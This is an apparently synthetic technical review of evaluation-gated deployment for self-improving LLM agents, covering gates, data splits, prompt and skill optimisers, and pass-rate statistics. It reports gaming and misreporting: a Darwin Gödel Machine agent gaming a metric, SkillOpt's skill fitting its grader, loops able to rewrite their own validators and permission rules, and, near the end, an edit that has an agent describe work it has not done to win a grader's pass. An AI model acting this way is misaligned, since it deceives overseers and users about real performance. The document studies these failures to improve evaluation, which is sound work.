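# Evaluation-gated deployment of self-improving LLM agents

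## How a self-improving agent is changed and checked

An LLM agent is a program that gives a large language model a task and a set of tools, and lets the model work in steps, such as opening a file, running a command, or checking the output and trying again, until it stops. An agent is self-improving if an automated loop revises it based on its own past runs. Under evaluation-gated deployment, the revised agent replaces the one in use only if it does well enough on a fixed set of test cases. Software teams have run automated tests before releasing changes for decades, but here a model writes the changes, and the same test cases are often used both to guide the search for changes and to approve the result.

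Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, call an agent self-evolving if it modifies its parameters, context, tools or architecture, based on its own runs or feedback, to do better later. The change has to persist, so a correction that lasts for only one conversation does not count. They concede that full autonomy remains a goal. In most working systems, people still pick the test cases, write the graders and decide which parts of the agent may change. Most direct research on evaluation gates dates from 2026, and much of it is in preprints, some of which use small models or have a single author.

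### The loop

The version in use, called the incumbent, first runs on a batch of tasks. A trace records each run's inputs, model outputs, tool calls and result. Graders then mark each run pass or fail. A grader may be a unit test, a format check, or a second model with a written rubric. The fixed cases and their graders make up the evaluation suite. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) models the loop on software releases and, where a program check exists, lets that check overrule the grading model.

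A failed run calls for an edit to the harness (the code and text around the model, including prompts, tools, memory and control flow) only if the harness caused the failure. A run may fail because the harness doesn't preserve the working directory between commands, which an edit can fix, or because the model mistyped a command, which doesn't call for an edit. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) gives a workable test for telling the two kinds of failure apart. If the model found the right fix but an edit tool rejected its patch format, the harness is at fault. If every tool call ran cleanly and every retry still failed on the substance, the loop should leave the harness alone, because no edit to it will supply knowledge that the model lacks. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures mechanically, grouping two failed runs together only if they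 match on what the grader finally rejected, which habit of the agent the trace shows, and how that habit contributed to the failure.

The proposer, the model or program that writes candidate changes, drafts an edit based on the most common failures. In Self-Harness, the proposer is the agent's own model, and its edits are small. For example, one edit that passed testing for MiniMax M2.5 adds a message after 50 tool messages, saying that the agent appears stuck and should choose the smallest remaining step.

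The edited agent, called the candidate, runs on the suite, and an acceptance rule, or gate, determines whether it replaces the incumbent. A suite score used to rank candidates serves as a fitness function, a term from evolutionary search. Rejected candidates go into a log. An accepted one becomes the incumbent for the next round, and eventually some version goes out to users. Zhang's AgentDevel stops the rounds when few new fixes appear, when the gate keeps rejecting candidates, or when breakages start to increase.

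### What an edit can touch

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes much the same loop. The paper's list of what the loop may revise includes prompt templates, retrieval policies and tool descriptions, but also validators, permission rules and new regression tests. The last three help keep an agent in check, so the loop can rewrite some of its own restraints.

Sources define the harness differently. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026), a blog post from the agent-software company LangChain, separates model, harness and context, and counts instructions and skills kept outside the shared code as context. A skill is a reusable written procedure that the agent loads when a task calls for it. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) includes memory, skills and system prompts in the harness. This wider sense is more useful for thinking about gates, because gating poses the same problem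 whichever file has changed.

All of these differ more sharply from the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, than they do from each other. *ENGRAM* (2026) sorts self-improvement methods by whether they update the weights of the acting model or only the experience, skills and prompts stored outside it. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue for changing text because people can read it, it takes effect quickly, and other models can share it. A reviewer can compare two versions of a skill line by line and delete one bad sentence. After retraining, a team can restore an old copy of the weights, but it can't remove a single bad change by deleting a sentence.

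A single text edit can still cause a sudden drop in an agent's accuracy. The same paper reports a case from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across simulated apps, in which a model rewrote all of its accumulated notes at every step. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes. This is only one case, and the method rewrites everything at once.

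Smaller edits cause less obvious problems. A new memory entry changes which notes the agent retrieves for an old question, or a revised skill changes how it calls a tool, and a task that used to work fails even though the model is the same. Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026) call this harness-level forgetting in *Harness Continual Learning*. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports this pattern for lessons that an agent draws from single episodes. Many of these lessons helped on similar tasks but did harm on slightly less similar ones, and broad lessons did more harm than specific ones.

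### Accepting an edit and releasing a version

Papers use "promote" for two different decisions. During the search, the loop keeps or discards each edit, and the next round builds on the edits it keeps. At release, a person or an automated process determines whether users get the resulting version. The release bar is the condition a version must meet on the suite before users get it.

Keeping a bad edit during the search is less serious than releasing it, because the edit affects customers only after release. Until then it wastes computing time, and a later round may undo it. *SAGE* (2026), which concerns agents that edit their own skill document, is more pessimistic and warns that a gate that trades away mastered behaviour for a better average can leave the search in a dead end.

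Simple loops deploy an update as soon as it passes evaluation. In OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents*, a tutorial built around an agent that summarises drug-approval documents, a prompt that reaches the target score replaces the baseline, and a version history allows a return to an older prompt. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates evaluation from full deployment. A candidate that fails the offline test goes no further. One that passes gets a canary release, in which it handles a limited share of real requests under an explicit stop condition. If it fails at this stage, the previous version is restored. Splitting the traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises. An agent with consequential tools needs tighter limits on which tools it may use and how often, because restoring the old configuration does not undo actions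 such as sending an email.

The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites a recommendation by Ponduru for more stages, starting with replaying old tasks and continuing through a sandbox, a canary release and independent review to wider release. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a rollback has to restore search indexes and software dependencies as well as the visible memory or code.

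### Who sees which cases

The proposer reads traces from the development data, so it can write an edit that works only on those cases, sometimes with no visible sign of this in the edit. The gate uses scores from the selection set, which papers also call the dev or validation set. Even if the proposer never sees the selection cases, the loop keeps edits that score well on them, so over many rounds the kept edits come to fit those cases. A held-out set contains cases that neither the proposer nor the gate ever uses. Its score is the least biased estimate of performance on new tasks, provided that those tasks resemble the held-out cases.

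Shah and Kathrotia ran a small trial on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, with 12 development cases, 8 validation cases and 40 held-out ones. One proposed edit raised the agent's limit from 12 turns to 18. Accuracy rose sharply on the development cases but fell on the validation cases, and the gate rejected the edit. A separate selection set is meant to catch such edits, but this is thin evidence that it works, because a single task out of eight moves the score by 12.5 points and the gate would have rejected the edit anyway for exceeding a cap on token use.

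Self-Harness calls one of its splits "held-out", and the proposer has no access to that split's traces. But the gate uses the split's scores in every round, which makes it a selection set. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, MiniMax M2.5 went from 40.5% to 61.9% on this split, whose cases had helped to choose the edits. AgentDevel uses one set for both diagnosis and the gate, which is weaker during the search, but it also has a separate test set that it uses only once, at the end.

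| Loop | Proposer learns from | Gate reads scores from | Untouched until the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Kathrotia | development cases | validation cases | test cases from two projects |
| Zhang and colleagues (Self-Harness) | "held-in" split | "held-in" and "held-out" splits | none reported |
| Zhang (AgentDevel) | training set | the same training set | test set |
| Kang and colleagues | feedback from recent runs | validation cases and a sample of older ones | separate test sets |

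### Candidates A and B

Suppose a suite has 100 cases and the incumbent passes 80. The proposer offers two edits. Candidate A passes 9 cases that the incumbent fails (fixes) and fails 6 that the incumbent passes (regressions), so it scores 80 + 9 − 6 = 83. Candidate B has 8 fixes and no regressions, so it scores 88.

| Candidate A | A passes | A fails | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Incumbent passes | 74 | 6 | 80 |
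| Incumbent fails | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

| Candidate B | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Incumbent passes | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Incumbent fails | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

A score of 83 shows only that fixes outnumber regressions by three. It could come from three fixes and no regressions, or from 20 fixes and 17 regressions. B's score of 88 could likewise include anywhere from 0 to 12 regressions, and only the four cells show that B had none.

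Counting only fixes would favor A, which has nine to B's eight. Zhang's AgentDevel tracks both fixes and regressions as rates. A breaks 6 of the 80 cases that worked (7.5%) and fixes 9 of the 20 that failed (45%), while B breaks none and fixes 40%. Neither the rates nor the total accounts for how much each case matters. If A's nine fixes concern date formats and its six regressions concern refunds, A does more harm than good even though its score rises by three points.

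### Three kinds of gate

A fixed threshold requires a set score, regardless of how the incumbent performs. OpenAI's tutorial gives 0.8 as an example target, with up to ten tries before the loop alerts an engineer. The accompanying code is looser in one respect, because a summary passes if three of the four graders approve it or if their average score reaches 0.85. With a threshold of 80 out of 100 cases, A, B and the incumbent all pass, so this gate alone gives no reason to replace the incumbent.

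A comparison with the incumbent checks whether the candidate is better than what it would replace. Greedy acceptance, the simplest form, keeps any candidate with a higher total than the incumbent, so it accepts both A and B.

A limit on regressions is checked case by case. *HarnessX* (2026) has the strictest limit, rejecting any edit that breaks even one task the agent had solved, with two attempts allowed per task. Kang and colleagues require a minimum gain on current tasks, limit regressions on a sample of older ones, and check that the candidate's outputs are valid.

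| Gate and setting | Candidate A (83) | Candidate B (88) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, at least 80 | pass | pass |
| Fixed threshold, at least 85 | fail | pass |
| Higher total than the incumbent | pass | pass |
| No regressions | fail | pass |
| At most 6 regressions | pass | pass |

The rule in Self-Harness accepts an edit if the number of passes falls on neither split and rises on at least one. It compares only the total passes on each split, so it doesn't limit regressions. Suppose the 100 cases are divided into halves, with five of candidate A's fixes and three of its regressions in one half, and the other four fixes and three regressions in the other. Passes rise in both halves, so the rule accepts A even though it breaks six cases. If all nine fixes are in one half and all six regressions are in the other, the rule rejects A.

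### What the evidence has to settle

An agent can pass a case on one run and fail it on the next with no edit in between, so some of B's eight fixes may be luck. SAGE criticizes the plain score gate for keeping lucky edits. Accepting a change that does not improve true performance is called a false acceptance (papers also say false commit or false promotion). Choosing among many candidates increases this risk, because the winner tends to be a lucky one. The overstatement is the gain on the selection set minus the gain on the held-out set. If B gained 8 points on the first and 3 on the second, the overstatement would be 5 points.

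B's table covers only 100 cases, so it can't show whether anything broke outside them. Even if each edit passes its own check, a series of edits can still cause a regression. In one HarnessX run, five edits of the same type passed the no-regression gate, and a sixth then brought a visible drop of 14%, though no single edit had violated the rule. HarnessX attributes the drop to interactions between the edits that were too small for a check on each edit to catch.

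An evaluation suite may not measure what matters. One grader in OpenAI's tutorial gives full marks to a summary of roughly 100 words, and another checks whether the chemical names in the source appear in the summary. A 100-word list of those names would satisfy both. The tutorial also uses a text-similarity score and a judging model, which should catch such a crude case, but a prompt can still gain points from the judging model's mistakes.

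## How published optimisers use an evaluation suite to choose changes

In 2023, several research groups began letting language models write prompts and using test scores to decide which prompts to keep. OPRO, from *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), gives a model earlier instructions with their scores and prompts it to write a better one. Its best instructions beat hand-written ones by up to 8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Promptbreeder (2023) evolves a population of prompts, along with the instructions the model follows to mutate them. DSPy (2023) handles applications that make several model calls. The developer supplies a metric, and DSPy runs the application on training examples and puts runs that score well into the prompts as worked examples.

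*SAGE* describes how later systems moved from optimising prompts to optimising agents' skills. Most of the evidence for all these optimisers comes from their developers, who test their own systems on benchmarks and report the final version's score.

### MIPROv2: a pool of instructions

MIPROv2, which grew out of DSPy and a 2024 paper by Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, prepares its instructions and examples before the search starts. A model uses a description of the data and the program to draft several instructions for each prompt in the application. The optimiser also collects sets of worked examples from successful training runs. A candidate combines one instruction and one example set for every prompt. An application with two prompts, and ten instructions and ten example sets for each, has 10,000 possible candidates, too many to test.

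Bayesian optimisation makes the search practical. After each trial, the optimiser updates a statistical model that predicts a combination's score, then uses the predictions to pick the next combination. Each trial uses only a sample of the validation set. At intervals, the optimiser takes a candidate with a high average score on these samples and runs it on the full set. At the end, it returns the candidate with the best full-set score. Candidates do not have to beat an incumbent during the search. The optimiser uses the validation set both to score every trial and to choose the final version, so more trials mean more reuse of the same cases.

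*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares its own optimiser with MIPROv2 on six benchmarks, from multi-step question answering to competition maths, with separate test sets. With GPT-4.1 Mini, MIPROv2 raised the average test score from 53.0 to 58.7 and improved all six scores. With the smaller Qwen3 8B, it raised the average by only 2.6 points, and three of the six scores fell below those of the unoptimised system. The largest fall was on AIME-2025, from 27.3 to 20.0. AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, so this is a loss of about two problems, and the developers of a competing optimiser ran the experiment. Still, a search that picks the version with the best validation score can evidently return one that does worse on new cases than the original system.

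### GEPA: a frontier of candidates

GEPA writes new candidates throughout the search. It splits its training data into feedback cases, whose traces it can learn from, and validation cases, which supply only scores. In each round it runs an existing candidate on a small batch of feedback cases. A model then uses the traces, the scores and any text from the grader, such as a compiler error, to rewrite one prompt. GEPA runs the new version on the same batch. If the average score rises, GEPA adds the new version to a pool of candidates and scores it on every validation case. Otherwise GEPA drops it.

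In GEPA, a rewrite has to beat its parent only on a small batch of cases to join the pool of candidates, and it stays there even if it does badly on the full validation set. The validation scores determine which candidates GEPA rewrites next. For each validation case, GEPA records which candidates have the best score so far. It skips any candidate if another scores at least as well on every case and better on at least one, then picks at random from the rest, favouring those that are best on many cases. When the budget runs out, it returns the candidate with the highest validation average.

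In the earlier example, candidate B passes every case the incumbent passes and eight more, so GEPA would stop building on the incumbent. It would keep candidate A. A fixes nine failing cases and B fixes eight, so A must pass at least one case that B fails. GEPA would pick A about 49% of the time, whereas a no-regression gate would have rejected it.

Agrawal and colleagues keep such candidates because a search that always refines the current leader tends to get stuck. In their tests with Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks, refining only the leader raised the average test score by 6.1 points, while using the frontier raised it by 12.4. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the leader-only search ended at 30.4, below the original prompts' 36.9. The original prompts were also in the pool, so the winning version must have scored at least as well on validation but worse on the test.

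GEPA used most of its rollouts, which are scored runs of the system, on validation cases. Its budgets ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts per benchmark, but it needed only 79 to 737 rollouts on feedback cases to reach its best prompts. With 300 validation cases, the HotpotQA budget of 6,871 rollouts would allow at most 22 scorings of the full set.

On the six test sets, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2 with GPT-4.1 Mini and from 45.2 to 54.9 with Qwen3 8B. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that updates the model's weights, averaged 48.9 with Qwen3 8B after 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, but it scored higher than GEPA on AIME-2025 (38.0 against 32.0). A variant of GEPA that merges prompts from different candidates scored about a point higher than GEPA with GPT-4.1 Mini but more than two points lower with Qwen3 8B.

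### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an archive of agents

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent rewrite its own code. The search starts with one agent and builds an archive of agents. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the log of a coding task, proposes a change to its own program and implements it.

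Each new agent first attempts ten tasks. Agents that do well go on to larger subsets, up to 200 tasks from SWE-bench, so little compute goes to broken agents. An agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It doesn't have to beat its parent, so a weak agent can become the ancestor of a strong one.

That rule is very loose, but it applies only to the search. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats adopting an archived agent for later tasks as a separate step.

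After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first one. On Polyglot, a benchmark of coding exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Shah and Kathrotia, who group the system with a successor, say the agents' inventions include a peer-review step and editing tools that locate changes by line. The 50.0% is a selection score, because the same SWE-bench tasks also guided the search. One of the agents also gamed a metric, which a score alone wouldn't show.

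### SkillOpt: a cap on edits and a memory of failures

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trains a single skill file and keeps the model that uses it fixed. At each step, the agent attempts a batch of training tasks, 40 by default. A second model, the optimiser, examines the failed and successful traces in groups of eight, because a fix based on a single failure tends to be too specific. It then proposes lines to add, delete or replace. SkillOpt merges and ranks these proposals, and applies at most four per step at the start of training and at most two towards the end, so that no single step rewrites the whole file.

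SkillOpt then runs the edited skill on the full selection set and accepts it only if its total is strictly higher than the current one. ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent finds and moves objects, is split into 39 training tasks, 140 selection tasks and 134 test tasks, so one more success among the 140 is enough for acceptance. SkillOpt tests every proposal on the same selection set over four passes through the training data.

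SkillOpt stores rejected edits in a buffer, with the drop in score each one caused, and gives the optimiser this record for the rest of the pass. After each pass, it also compares the old and new skill on 20 training tasks and writes longer-term advice into a protected part of the file, though this advice must pass the same gate as the edits.

SkillOpt raised GPT-5.5's average test score on six benchmarks from 58.8 without a skill to 82.3. It came first or tied for first in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness tested. Only one to four updates per benchmark passed the gate, though each could contain several edits. A later study, which Wei and colleagues reproduce, reports that SkillOpt raised GPT-5.5's score on SpreadsheetBench from 37.4% to 76.2%, close to the original gain. Optimising the harness as well as the skill raised the same model's score to 85.8%.

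Some of the gain on SpreadsheetBench comes from fitting the grader, which reads cell values. After optimisation, the skill writes computed numbers into the sheet even when the task mentions formulas such as XLOOKUP. This suits the benchmark but would be worse for a user who wanted a spreadsheet that updates itself, and no case in the suite would penalise the edit that introduced it.

If test scores guided the choice of settings in SkillOpt, its headline scores are a little too high. On three benchmarks, those scores are 87.3, 80.7 and 66.9, equal to the best that any setting reached in the paper's sweeps on the usual data split. The default settings gave 87.1, 77.5 and 61.3. With the defaults, the gains over no skill would still be large (9, 36 and 24 points).

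The paper also reports results with parts of the optimiser removed. Without the buffer of rejected edits, the three scores fell by 1.6, 4.6 and 2.4 points. Without the longer-term advice and the notes that the optimiser keeps for itself, SpreadsheetBench fell from 77.5 to 55.0. Smaller differences are hard to interpret, because two entries that appear to use identical settings differ by 4.8 points on the maths benchmark, twice the apparent effect of the buffer there. No run removed the gate, so its contribution can't be determined from this comparison.

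Two later systems use a similar memory. *TeleTune* (2026) keeps edits only if a development score rises, and it feeds back the edits rejected since the last success. *AtomSearch* (2026) records which cases each edit repaired or broke. It also searches a tree of edits, because some edits help only after another edit has been made, and a gate that requires an immediate gain from every step would reject the earlier edit.

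### Self-Harness: several edits per round

Self-Harness also uses information from earlier attempts, but its edits can change the harness code as well as the instructions. In each round the proposer gets the clusters of failures, starting with those that are common and look fixable, along with a record of behaviour worth preserving and summaries of earlier edits. It drafts several edits, each of which addresses one cause of failure and changes only the part of the harness involved.

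Zhang and colleagues tested each edit separately, running every task twice and applying their two-split rule to the combined passes from both runs. Their percentages on Terminal-Bench correspond to 43 tasks in the split the proposer learns from and 21 in the other. Two runs of these 64 tasks make 128 attempts, and one extra pass among them can be enough to accept an edit.

When several edits pass in the same round, the loop merges the compatible ones. The merged version replaces the incumbent without having to outscore it. The next round scores the merged version only to set a new baseline, so two edits that help separately but conflict when combined could lower that baseline. Zhang and colleagues report that no promoted harness lowered the score on either split, but their algorithm doesn't guarantee this for merged versions.

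Scores rose on both splits in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. The largest gain was for GLM-5 on AppWorld, from 44.4% to 85.0% of 180 tasks. Two rules account for much of the change in the final harness: retrieve every page of records before changing anything, and return an answer only if the task asks for one. Other gains were tiny. For example, GLM-5 rose from 48.5% to 50.0% on the 33 SWE-bench tasks whose traces the proposer never received, a difference of one pass in 66 attempts.

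Wei and colleagues recommend fresh cases for any edit or merge that depends on previous results, because the gate reuses both splits. The AppWorld gain is too large to plausibly be luck alone, but the SWE-bench gain is small and gives little reason to prefer the new harness.

### What produced the gains

| System | Condition for keeping a change | Main reported gain | Did the same cases guide the search? |
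|---|---|---|---|
| MIPROv2 | best full validation score at the end | 53.0 to 58.7, six benchmarks, GPT-4.1 Mini | no |
| GEPA | beats its parent on a small batch; best validation average wins | 53.0 to 65.2, same benchmarks and model | no |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | runs and can still edit code | 20.0% to 50.0%, SWE-bench | yes |
| SkillOpt | strictly higher selection score | 58.8 to 82.3, six benchmarks, GPT-5.5 | not through the gate |
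| Self-Harness | neither split falls, at least one rises | 44.4% to 85.0%, AppWorld, GLM-5 | yes |

The rows differ in models, tasks and starting points, so they can't be used to rank the optimisers. They support the claim that editing text and code around a fixed model can bring large gains on the benchmarks tested. GEPA also has some support from outside its own team. Yang and colleagues ran it as a rival method on their six benchmarks, and it raised GPT-5.5's average by 14.6 points compared with using no skill.

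It is less clear how much of that is due to the search. In the same experiment, a skill written by a human expert averaged 73.7, slightly above GEPA's 73.4, and a skill that GPT-5.5 wrote in one attempt, without testing, averaged 66.5. SkillOpt gained 23.5 points overall but beat the human-written skill by 8.6, so much of its gain was available from good instructions alone. A team with a mature agent should expect a smaller gain, because an agent that starts with almost no instructions is easier to improve.

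The final score is also weak evidence about individual changes. SkillOpt gained 39 points on OfficeQA with a single accepted update, but that update may account for only part of the gain, because the run started from a 145-token skill and the gain is measured against using no skill at all. When several updates are accepted, one may produce the entire gain while another does harm. The *SAGE* experiments, which reran SkillOpt's gate with other models, found accepted edits that broke between 2.5% and 42.8% of the cases the skill had already solved, depending on the benchmark.

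A separate test set at least prevents the selection score from being treated as a measure of performance. Agrawal and colleagues report a smaller gap between validation and test scores for GEPA's instructions than earlier work had found, and other experiments directly measure how much selection scores overstate the performance of GEPA and MIPROv2. Even a score on test data that wasn't used for selection can't establish that GEPA's prompts will help on later tasks.

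Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, did not use their held-out tasks to propose edits, select them or decide when to stop. Each search had ten rounds with five proposals per round. In six settings, held-out scores rose by 2.75 to 6.41 points, much less than SkillOpt's average gain. The cleaner split, the harder tasks and the stronger starting agents may each explain part of the difference. They ran only one search for most conditions. Running every task five times reduces the noise in the final agent's score, but it can't show whether a second search would have found an equally good agent.

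## What a pass rate can show, and how to set a threshold

Suppose a team runs one finished version of an agent once on 100 test cases and releases it if at least 90 pass. A suite of this size is realistic, since 100 prompts is the minimum in GitLab's *UX maturity guidelines for AI-assisted features*. The version's true pass rate is the share it would pass of all the tasks the suite represents. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test cases as a random sample of those tasks, so the score is an estimate of the true pass rate, with an error the team can calculate.

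### The error in one score

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the true one. For a pass rate p on n independent cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 90 passes out of 100, that is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 84.1% to 95.9%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

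This shortcut is unreliable for small suites and for pass rates near 100%. If an agent passes 20 cases out of 20, the formula gives an error of zero, as if the agent could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated results and found that with 100 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities instead. For 90 passes out of 100, it runs from 82.4% to 95.1%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because the exact one is usually wider than necessary. The extra width makes a release gate more cautious, so the exact interval is a reasonable default for that purpose.

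When every case passes, the lower limit on the true pass rate can be calculated by hand. An agent with a true pass rate of 86.1% has a 5% chance of passing 20 cases in a row, because 0.861 to the power 20 is about 0.05. Passing 20 out of 20 therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a true rate of at least 86.1%, so the agent could still fail about 14% of the time. The same calculation gives the number of cases needed to support a higher rate.

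| True rate to support at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Requiring 299 straight passes also rejects most agents that should pass. An agent with a true pass rate of 99.5% passes all 299 cases only 22% of the time.

### How often the wrong version clears the bar

Binomial probabilities also give the chance that a version with a known true pass rate meets a given threshold. The next table compares a threshold of 90 passes out of 100 cases with a threshold of 96, the lowest score that supports a true pass rate above 90% at 95% confidence.

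| True pass rate | Chance of at least 90 passes | Chance of at least 96 passes |
|---|---:|---:|
| 85% | 9.9% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 58% | 2.4% |
| 93% | 91% | 16% |
| 95% | 99% | 44% |

An agent whose true pass rate is five points below the requirement clears the simple bar about one time in ten. It almost never clears the stricter bar, but an agent with a true rate of 95% fails that bar more often than it passes. With 100 cases, a team has to decide whether it would rather risk accepting a weak agent or rejecting a good one.

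More test cases reduce both the chance of accepting an agent that is too weak and the chance of rejecting one that is good enough. Suppose the gate should accept an agent with a true pass rate of 90% at most 5% of the time, and a better agent at least 80% of the time. By the normal approximation, this takes about 180 cases if the better agent's true rate is 95%, and about 1,300 if it is 92%. These figures assume that the team picked the version before seeing its score. If the team picks the highest scorer from many candidates, it needs more cases to keep the same error limits.

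### Identical runs and related cases

Running the same agent twice on the same suite usually gives two different scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. Within each configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even with the temperature (how randomly the model picks its words) set to zero, because the software running the model still rounds and batches calculations differently each time. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file while the other searched the whole directory, and only the second fixed the bug.

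The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points on 500 tasks and would be about 3.4 points on 100 tasks of the same kind. The average can also stay steady while individual cases change. In Snowflake's *Evaluate and Gate a Lending Agent with Cortex Agent Evaluations*, average scores differed by at most 0.03 between identical runs, but the agent changed which tools it called on 11 of 40 questions.

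Repeating each case reduces this run-to-run noise, but it can't make up for having too few cases. The variance of the score is (B + W/K)/n, where B is the variation in true pass rates between cases, W is the average variation between runs of one case, K is the number of runs per case and n is the number of cases. In Miller's example, true pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Compared with one run per case, two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs cuts it by more than two thirds.

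A common mistake is to count repeated runs as new cases. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 results as independent cases gave a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct figure was 7.3. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes about nine full runs per agent to reliably detect a two-point improvement, and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. These figures are for performance on the same 500 tasks. More runs of those tasks won't show whether the improvement carries over to other tasks.

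Cases that share a source cause a similar problem. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error three times as large. A suite built from customer tickets may contain several variants of one complaint. If 100 cases consist of 20 groups of five, and the cases in a group always pass or fail together, the suite has only 20 independent observations. The standard error at a 90% pass rate is then 6.7 points instead of 3. Suites that grow by adding variants of past failures are especially likely to contain such groups. Miller's correction relies on having many groups, and Bowyer and colleagues found that with few groups it also gives intervals that are too narrow.

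### Passing once or passing every time

When a case is run k times, pass@k is the chance that at least one run succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, which handle the same kind of request again and again. An agent that passes a case 90% of the time is almost certain to pass at least one of eight independent runs, but has only a 43% chance of passing all eight (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43).

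On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs, but it succeeded in all eight runs on about 25% of tasks. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, it would have succeeded in all eight runs on about 2% of them. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely, so a team can't estimate the eight-run success rate by raising the overall pass rate to the eighth power. It has to estimate the eight-run rate for each task and then average those estimates.

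Raising a single case's observed pass rate to the fifth power gives an estimate of its chance of passing five runs in a row, but Milletarì and Kundu show that this estimate is biased upwards. For a case that passes 8 of 10 runs, it gives 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33%. Counting the possible sets of five runs gives 22%, because 56 of the 252 sets contain only passes. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses the first method with only five runs per task, so its figures for consecutive successes are probably too high.

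Passing every time is usually the better measure for a release bar, because a customer gets one attempt and can't choose the best of eight. Passing at least once makes sense when something can pick out the good run, as unit tests can for code. Some test setups rerun failed cases and count a pass on the second try, which turns a single-run score into an at-least-once score. If every case has an 85% chance of passing, rerunning failures once raises the expected score to 97.75%.

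The gap between the two measures has persisted across several generations of models. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026 five times on each task, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash got 54% of one group of 48 tasks right at least once in three attempts, but only 31% right all three times. GPT-6 Astra showed no gap on another group of tasks.

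The choice of measure can change whether a new version is released. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after reinforcement fine-tuning on about 500 business tasks. Single-run pass rates rose in all five business areas, by 3.9 to 14.5 points. The share of tasks solved at least once in five runs didn't differ significantly between the two versions, and at 20 runs it was almost the same. A gate based on passing at least once would have given little reason to release the fine-tuned version, even though it was clearly better for users.

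Requiring every run to pass means setting a lower threshold or having a much better agent. An agent with the same chance of passing every case must pass 98.7% of single runs to pass all eight runs on 90% of cases. Testing this way also takes eight times as many runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) suggests a simpler summary that sorts tasks into those the agent solves always, sometimes and never. Even a perfect record on repeated runs applies only to the exact wording in the suite, and Rabanser and colleagues found that many models still had trouble when the same request was phrased differently.

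### When the grader is wrong

All of these calculations assume that a recorded pass is a real success. τ-bench checks whether the final database matches the expected one and whether the agent's replies contain the required information. An agent can pass both checks and still break the shop's policy, for example by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it. The answer key may also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

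How much grader errors change a pass rate depends on how often the grader passes good runs and how often it passes bad ones. If an agent has a true pass rate of 0.85, and the grader passes 95% of its good runs and 20% of its bad ones, the observed rate is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.8375. A second agent has a true rate of 0.80, but its bad runs look more convincing and the grader passes half of them. Its observed rate is higher, at 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.86.

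An 85% threshold would on average reject the better agent and accept the worse one. Adding test cases makes this outcome more certain, because the error is in the grading. An edit could cause this error by making the agent end failed runs by confidently describing work it hasn't done, and a loop that keeps high-scoring edits will tend to keep this one.

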